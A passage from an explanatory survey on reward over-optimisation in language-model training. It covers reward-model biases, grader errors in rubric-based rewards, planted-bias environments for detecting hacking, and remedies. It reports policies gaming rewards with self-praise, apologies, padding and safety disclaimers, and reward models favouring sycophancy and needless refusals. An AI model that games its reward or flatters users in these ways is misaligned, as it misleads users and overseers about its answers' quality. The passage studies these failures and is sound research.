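Selecting the highest-scoring answer partly selects for luck. Suppose the proxy score $\hat{X}$ is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ that averages zero. If both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$E[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = E[X] + \big(\hat{x} - E[X]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

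When the noise varies as much as the quality does, the ratio is one half. An answer that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality only 1.5 points above average, and the other 1.5 points are luck. It is still better, on average, than an answer that scores 2 points above average. The ratio is always positive, so under these assumptions noise shrinks the expected gain in quality from a higher proxy score but never reverses it.

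The gold scores did fall, so something else must have caused the drop. Noise with occasional enormous errors could have caused it, since such noise would break the formula's assumptions. Gao and colleagues mainly blame drift away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps.

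### Staying close and retraining

A KL penalty, which is meant to limit drift, helped in these experiments only by ending the drift sooner. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty, so Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects more generally that a penalty narrows the search, but the policy still maximises the wrong reward within the narrower region.

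Another option is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. With the illustrative values above, a policy whose gain had fallen to zero at $d = 12.2$ would instead gain about 6.8 if it covered the same distance in four rounds. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as good for its round as the original was for the start of training. Wang and colleagues cite later experiments in which retraining slowed over-optimisation, but each round brought less improvement than the one before.

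### How far the data allow a policy to go

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They prove that, if true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

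The formula comes from the fact that the best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and contains no information about the rest, so it can't support a choice among more than $2M$. The KL limit also restricts the choice, since picking the best of $n$ answers moves the policy by a KL divergence of roughly $\log n$. The tighter limit determines the possible gain, so the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A policy that moves further than the data support gains nothing more and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

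To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, while one based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%.

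A curve based on plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form can't be determined from the smallest proxy, although the square root fit the larger ones better. The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy. Nobody has yet tested the formula by training a policy or with human preferences.

### What reward models overrate

These curves treat over-optimisation as a single quantity, but a policy exploits particular features that the reward model overrates. In one run in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model gave high scores to apologies, and the policy kept producing them until training collapsed. Other reward models have given high scores to needless refusals. DeepSeek encountered reward hacking when it trained R1 against a learned reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*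 (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks among the features that can raise a score.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated such features by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. The preference models they tested chose the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. A strong preference is not always an error, and reward models disagreed with people least often about lists, in around 15% of cases, because people like lists too. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time about jargon and vague claims.

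Some of this comes from the training data. When only one answer in a training pair had list formatting, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have amplified these preferences. On the rewritten answers, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

Bias towards agreeing with the user is probably the most worrying, because it can reward false statements. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models they tested then scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one 24% to 63% of the time. The model at the top of RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark for reward models, did so 31% of the time. Clear instructions to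 the labeller may not prevent this bias. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a Gemma model judged pairs of answers under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages flattery. A reward model fitted to those judgements still gave flattery a positive weight.

Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Training a policy on scores that penalise doubt gives it an incentive to sound certain, whether or not it is right.

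Length bias matters particularly when the user sets a length constraint. If a user asks for 50 words about photosynthesis, a reward model that favours long answers pushes the policy to exceed the limit. But newer reward models can have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on short and padded versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems, alongside wrong solutions. An older reward model favoured the padded versions. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, had overcorrected and were more likely to score a wrong solution above a correct one when the correct one was long.

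### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

One remedy for long answers is to subtract points for length, which mixes a simple rule into a learned reward. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Runs without the length penalty showed neither change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady, so the model had probably kept most of its knowledge.

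Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, because they take up words, and that reward models already favour confident answers. They use the term "reward bias substitution" for the general problem of a correction shifting bias elsewhere. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction removed the bias or shifted it, even if the true quality of every answer is known. To find out, developers have to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and measure several features of its output. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough of this evidence.

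Attempts to correct the reward model itself have had mixed results. Fein and colleagues found the direction in the network's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, and removed it. In the older reward model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The technique failed for agreement with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

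### Retraining on the reward model's own mistakes

All of these corrections require someone to name the bias first. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's errors without being told what to look for. To find good answers that the reward model underrates, REFORM uses a policy trained to write preferred answers. At each step, it considers the policy's five most probable next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward, with an added term meant to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward.

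Pathmanathan and Huang applied this search to 5% of the training pairs, kept the new answers that reversed the reward model's ranking, labelled them correctly and trained a new reward model on the original and new pairs together. On one dataset, this raised the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790, while a rival method, RRM, needed 340,296. They then tested the reward models on answers with added padding, repeated phrases, misspellings or capital letters. For example, the original reward model scored one answer about the burka 4.6 and a long-winded version of the same opinion −15.4. On average, REFORM's accuracy fell less under these changes than that of ordinary training or RRM, although it did slightly worse with capital letters.

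Accuracy on ordinary answers fell only slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other, or three and nine more mistakes on 512 test pairs. The reward model had to be retrained from scratch, however. When Pathmanathan and Huang only fine-tuned the existing model on the new examples, its accuracy on the second dataset dropped to 51.51%, hardly better than guessing.

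REFORM finds individual failures but not their causes, and Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that it finds every failure. It labels its new answers automatically, assuming that a policy trained to write good answers still does so while the search pushes it towards low rewards. Because it searches near the answers of fixed policies, it may miss the unusual text that a policy produces after long training.

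### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and change how the policy learns from it. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the reward, where an answer scores very highly but slight variations on it do not. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, a sudden jump in the score is probably a mistake.

Their method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a penalty from the training objective:

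$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ for its average reward and $\gamma$ for the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how quickly the reward changes as the weights change, and it is large on the sides of a sharp peak. Penalising it steers training towards broad, flat regions. To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly and computes it again. In one set-up, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

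The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers of Qwen 2.5 models better than a set of reference answers.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

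In these experiments, the KL penalty also seems to have done more than act as a form of early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, and at all three sizes the runs with a KL penalty still did better than those without one.

Reference resets replace the reference model with the current policy at intervals, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Ackermann and colleagues propose that resets work partly by leading training to flatter regions. In a summarisation experiment with a gold reward model, the size of the gradient and the Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's current answers both fell in the later part of each interval. Resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made almost no difference to a Qwen model that had already reached 82.5%.

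The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete, and the experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters. The method could also lead a policy to a flat region where the reward is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues saw no such case, but a bias towards agreeing with the user might be one, since it affects many similar answers in the same way. Their win rates might not show this bias, because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final answers. Answers that matched its own biases would therefore have counted as improvements.

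## Written rules judged by a language model

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe rubrics (lists of plain-language criteria) as a middle ground between code checks and learned reward models. Rubrics are useful in subjects such as medicine, where a good answer has many parts and can't be checked against a single solution. But a rubric may be incomplete, and the language model that applies it may misjudge an answer.

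### From criteria to a reward

Training needs a rubric for each of many thousands of prompts, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, working from a reference answer. They compared this with other rewards on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Policies trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Policies trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the writing model had a reference answer and 32.0% when it did not. A policy trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%, although HealthBench probably favours policies trained on rubrics because it uses rubrics for scoring.

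Each criterion also needs a weight. The grader then reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria, and decides whether each criterion holds. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault.

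The earlier photosynthesis rubric gives 5 points for naming the inputs, 3 for naming the outputs and −2 for a factual error. A complete and correct answer gets (5 + 3 + 2)/10, or 1, and the same answer with an error gets 0.8. Fifty repetitions of "green" get 0.2, because they contain no factual error. (Dividing by the positive points alone would give 1, 0.75 and 0. The two scales differ only by a constant offset and a scale factor, so GRPO's advantages are the same.) If the grader wrongly accepts "plants need light" as naming all the inputs, that answer gains 0.5.

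Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. This worked slightly better than adding up separate verdicts on each criterion, but a single mark doesn't show which criteria earned the reward.

### Verdicts that a stronger grader rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between the panel's score and the training reward comes from the grader, not the rubric.

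Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of the training grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

| | Weak, medicine | Weak, science | Strong, medicine | Strong, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, as a share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
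| New credits that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

Part of the rise in rejected credits under the weak grader might have occurred only because real improvements were running out while random errors continued. But the medical policy also got worse later in training on HealthBench, which used a different grader and different rubrics. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong grader, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in rejected credits to the smaller one.

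The rejected credits, 53,447 in all, fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. An example would be full credit for naming light, water and carbon dioxide when the answer names only light and water.
- In 34.6%, the grader counted something the answer merely implied. It might credit "states that photosynthesis releases oxygen" to an answer that says plants keep the air breathable.
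- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. A criterion about how light splits water might pass because the answer discusses water.

The photosynthesis examples are invented. The grader made the first group of errors even though it was explicitly instructed to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions across the groups. These proportions also barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have found more cases of the same errors and no new kinds.

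The panel's verdicts cannot be treated as ground truth, because its members agree with human experts only about as well as the strong training grader does. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with experts on a separate set of answers, using a score that averages accuracy on passes and failures. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong grader just over 80, and the weak grader 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. A difference of four to six points was therefore enough to separate a run that kept improving from one that began to decline, though each set-up was run only once.

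### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

Better grading did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy trained under the strong grader. Three judge models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
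| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. Over the course of training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer and went from 25.6% to 60.4%.

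Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A longer answer is more likely to include something on the list, and the rubric deducted little for padding. Longer answers also contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of content criteria an answer met. The policy probably made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

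This imbalance is hard to correct because rubric writers can list the facts an answer needs far more easily than all the ways it might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding penalties would help, so their evidence for this explanation is correlational.

The judges without a rubric were not neutral about length either. They were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, so the 78.4% might have been lower under other instructions. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, and all three judges reported it. Using the strong grader instead of the weak one still reduced the loss of overall quality considerably, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

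### The self-internalization gap

Running a panel of three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a diagnostic that needs no grader. The self-internalization gap, as it is called, compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its context.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric along with the prompt and writes ten answers. The same policy then assigns a probability to each of those answers twice, once with the rubric and once with the prompt alone. The gap is

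$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(y) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $y$. If a typical token has a log-probability of −0.5 with the rubric and −1.5 without it, the gap is −1. The average is normally negative, because the answers come from the policy with the rubric in view. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, unprompted, the answers it would write if it could see the criteria.

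This is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and by the panel's scores they were. In medicine, the original model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score (0.38) that the policy trained under the weak grader reached without seeing it.

Over the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak grader, the gap and the panel's score both stopped improving partway through, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. In tests with policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while stopping at the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, so the gap was a modestly better guide to when to stop.

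However, the gap cannot show that a rubric is incomplete, because it measures progress on the rubric's own criteria. In both runs with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges that were not given the rubric preferred the original model.

### Planting a known bias

Real graders have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment that adds a single known bias to the reward. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second checks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds it. An answer that scores 0.4 on the rubric but contains self-praise therefore receives 0.9, more than an answer that scores 0.8 without it.

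Qwen3-4B was trained in eight runs, one for each combination of four planted biases and two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests constraints on answers, and HealthBench. The policy exploited the bias in six of the runs. The table shows when the exploitation began and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
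|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | a particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Policies generally found a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. A likely reason is that training on the real task makes such a feature more common, so the policy collects the bonus more often. Six runs are too few to establish this rule, but *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports a compatible result for flaws in real judges: the flaw a policy exploits first depends on both how often the policy produces the pattern and how often the judge accepts it.

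The behaviour then seems to have spread faster when the model could easily produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and format was the only bias that spread slowly.

Self-praise did the most damage. The policy that learned it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bias and 42.8 for the original model. But a bonus of 0.5 for one feature is probably much cruder than most natural biases, and even the judge with no planted bias is a language model with biases of its own.

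Because CHERRL records when hacking began, researchers can also use it to test detection methods. Wang and colleagues built an agent that, without access to the planted bonus, compares answers from early and late in training. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. The comparison included only runs in which hacking had occurred, so it doesn't measure how often either method raises false alarms.

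### Changing the rubric during training

With a fixed rubric, a trick that satisfies a criterion once will satisfy it at every later training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in scores that Gao and colleagues had measured with learned reward models. They trained Qwen3-8B on science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. The score the stronger judge gave the model on a separate benchmark peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

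Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. With about half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's score still fell, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, studied short stories, where a judge's verdict is harder to check than in medicine. When they trained Qwen3-4B on a fixed rubric, the training reward rose nearly to its maximum, but the share of its stories that GPT-5.2 preferred to the original model's did not consistently improve. Some stories had stray non-English text mid-sentence, and repetition rose from 11.51 to 13.58 on a standard measure. The rubric's 13 criteria cover matters such as plot, character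 and pacing, and none explicitly mentions stray text or repetition.

They also trained policies on one criterion at a time. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Their method therefore starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest.

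The method also replaces absolute scores with comparisons. For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on each active criterion. A story that wins five of its seven comparisons on a criterion scores 5/7. The eight scores always average one half, so the policy can't raise every story's reward by finding a trick that works on the judge, although a story that uses the trick can still beat one that doesn't.

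Tests on FictionBench, a story benchmark, separate the effects of the two changes. The figures measure how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained policy's stories to the original model's.

| | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons between stories | 69.6% | 73.9% |

On stories, most of the gain came from the comparisons. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more factual, adding the criteria gradually mattered more. With absolute scores, this raised the improvement over the original model from 8.26% to 13.40%, and comparisons brought it to 14.60%. The order of the criteria made little difference, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one. On stories, random dropout raised the fixed rubric's win rate from 57.5% to 65.7% on FictionBench but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another benchmark.

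Professional annotators preferred the full method's stories 70.5% of the time over those from the original model. Repetition fell to 7.52, below the original level. The evidence that the method beats a fixed rubric comes from language-model judges, because the annotators did not compare the two.

### Code for counting and a model for style

A developer can also limit a grader's errors by giving it only the criteria that code cannot check. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check a prompt's hard constraints, which concern length, format and keywords, and uses QwQ-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, to check soft constraints such as style. Each part returns 1 only if the answer meets all the constraints that part checks, and the reward is the average of the two.

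The division matches what each checker does well. In a preliminary test, each checker had to pick the better of two answers when the other broke a constraint. Code succeeded 60.6% of the time on hard constraints and 13.2% on soft ones, while QwQ-32B succeeded 31.5% of the time on hard constraints and 48.1% on soft ones. QwQ-32B did worst on keywords and length, which both involve counting.

Peng and colleagues then removed parts of the method and used the rest to train Tülu 3 SFT, a version of Tülu 3 that has not had preference training. The table shows the model's scores on three instruction-following tests, including Multi-IF, which uses conversations with several turns, and CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraints.

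| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

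Checking only the hard constraints gave the weakest results, and the policy scored lower on CFBench than it had before training. However, about 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft, so this reward left most constraints unchecked. Using QwQ-32B to check every constraint lowered the score on each test by only two or three points. Replacing it with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that does not reason before it answers, lowered scores more on IFEval and Multi-IF but by only one point on CFBench. The training reward rose most when a language model did all the checking, and Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because such a reward is easier to hack.

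QwQ-32B is slow, and calculating rewards took about 80% of the time in each training step. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate its judgments, which reduced the hardware needed for grading from eight processors to one. The policy trained with this smaller grader scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 with QwQ-32B as the grader and 77.1 with the same small model before the extra training.

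VerIF checks constraints of both kinds but has no separate reward term for whether the response answers the request. If a user asks for a friendly explanation of photosynthesis in exactly 50 words, a friendly 50-word note about football could meet both constraints and score 1. Even so, general answers did not get worse, and the score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.9 to 22.0. Pyatkin and colleagues saw a large loss on the same benchmark after training on code checks alone. One possible reason for the difference is that Peng and colleagues derived VerIF's soft constraints from existing good answers, so meeting them may pull the policy towards similar answers. But Pyatkin and colleagues started from a model that had already been through preference training, and even after the loss it scored 21.3, almost the same as the VerIF policy. The comparison therefore cannot show that soft constraints would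 have prevented the loss.

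## The same task trained under each kind of reward

To compare two rewards fairly, researchers have to train the same model on the same task and change only the reward. Researchers in automatic summarisation did this years before chatbots became common. They usually compared a formula that counted words shared with a reference summary and a network trained on human ratings.

### Word overlap in summarisation

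The formula was ROUGE, which compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the words that the two share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest series that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the count divided by the reference's total, and precision is the count divided by the summary's total. The usual score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

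Suppose the reference is "plants turn light into sugar". The table scores two other five-word summaries against it.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| plants turn sugar into light | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| leaves make glucose from sunshine | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-1 gives a false summary a perfect score because the summary contains every word in the reference. The summary about leaves is accurate but scores zero on every version of ROUGE because it shares no words with the reference.

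In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a small network to summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One version only imitated human-written summaries. Another started the same way, then moved to reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a third combined the two objectives. For 100 articles, five raters then scored each summary from 1 to 10.

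| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone produced the highest ROUGE scores in the table and by far the least readable summaries, which often ended in broken sentences. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00. For the same article, the imitation model's summary scored 41.58 and the combined model's scored 44.00. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

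The combined version minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The imitation loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the human-written summary. The two losses are on different scales, so the weight $\gamma$ of 0.9984 doesn't mean that imitation had little influence. The imitation term keeps ordinary prose probable, much like the factor $p(y \mid x)$ that Yoon and colleagues found missing from constraint rewards. Adding imitation made the summaries readable again but not reliably accurate. The combined model's summary of the Button article still contained a garbled claim that he was someone's team mate.

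### A reward learned from ratings

ROUGE became popular because its average over many articles ranks summarisation systems fairly reliably, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each summary, and ROUGE is much worse at that. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries. The rank correlation was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, and people had rated only 39% of its top choices as good. A reward model trained on such ratings, which needed no reference summary, reached a correlation of 0.51 on summaries it had not seen, and 56% of its top choices were good.

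They then trained the same summarisation system with each reward. The version trained on ROUGE-L scored higher on ROUGE-L, 38.5 to 37.5. But three readers gave its summaries an average of 1.75 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.20 for the version trained on the learned reward. The readers rated the learned-reward summary higher for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE-L summary higher for 15%. Six of the ROUGE-L summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned-reward summaries.

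The readers saw summaries of only 20 articles, so these percentages are rough. Böhm and colleagues also stopped the model trained on the learned reward from adding sentences once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference, and this rule may have prevented some padding.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested stronger optimisation by picking summaries with best-of-$n$ sampling at increasing values of $n$ and measuring how often people preferred them to human-written ones. Quality peaked at a smaller $n$ with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

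ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It picked the summary that people preferred about 57% of the time when comparing summaries from models trained by imitation. For summaries from the model trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still picked the preferred summary 62% of the time.

The reward models could also be over-optimised. When the researchers optimised a policy hard enough against an early reward model, the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences, an extreme case of the decline that Gao and colleagues later measured. The learned reward supported more optimisation than ROUGE, but it required about 65,000 human comparisons, which took thousands of hours to collect, whereas ROUGE needs only the reference summaries that came with the data.

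### Better references help

Some of ROUGE's weakness comes from the reference summaries. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles that Paulus and Böhm both used, the labellers in *Learning to summarize* preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, so a policy trained to match such references has a poor target. Once a policy writes better summaries than the references, as the one trained on human feedback did for Reddit posts, matching the references more closely can make its summaries worse.

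Word overlap can work much better with strong references. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU, a similar formula from machine translation, to train models to follow general instructions. With answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet as references, BLEU agreed with human judgements about as often as powerful reward models did. The paper found BLEU "surprisingly effective" when used directly as the reward.

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to translate using BLEU, COMETKiwi (a network trained on human judgements of translation quality), or the sum of the two as the reward. The table gives the results for English-to-Chinese translation, including scores on XCOMET, another learned measure not used in any reward.

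| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| Sum of both | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |

Training on BLEU more than doubled the BLEU score but left XCOMET slightly below its starting value. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on BLEU to translate from Chinese to English, both learned measures, COMETKiwi and XCOMET, fell. Training on COMETKiwi improved all three scores, though XCOMET may share some of COMETKiwi's errors. Training on the sum of BLEU and COMETKiwi gave the highest BLEU score, so adding the learned measure did not reduce the gain in BLEU here.

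### Rules and model verifiers in mathematics

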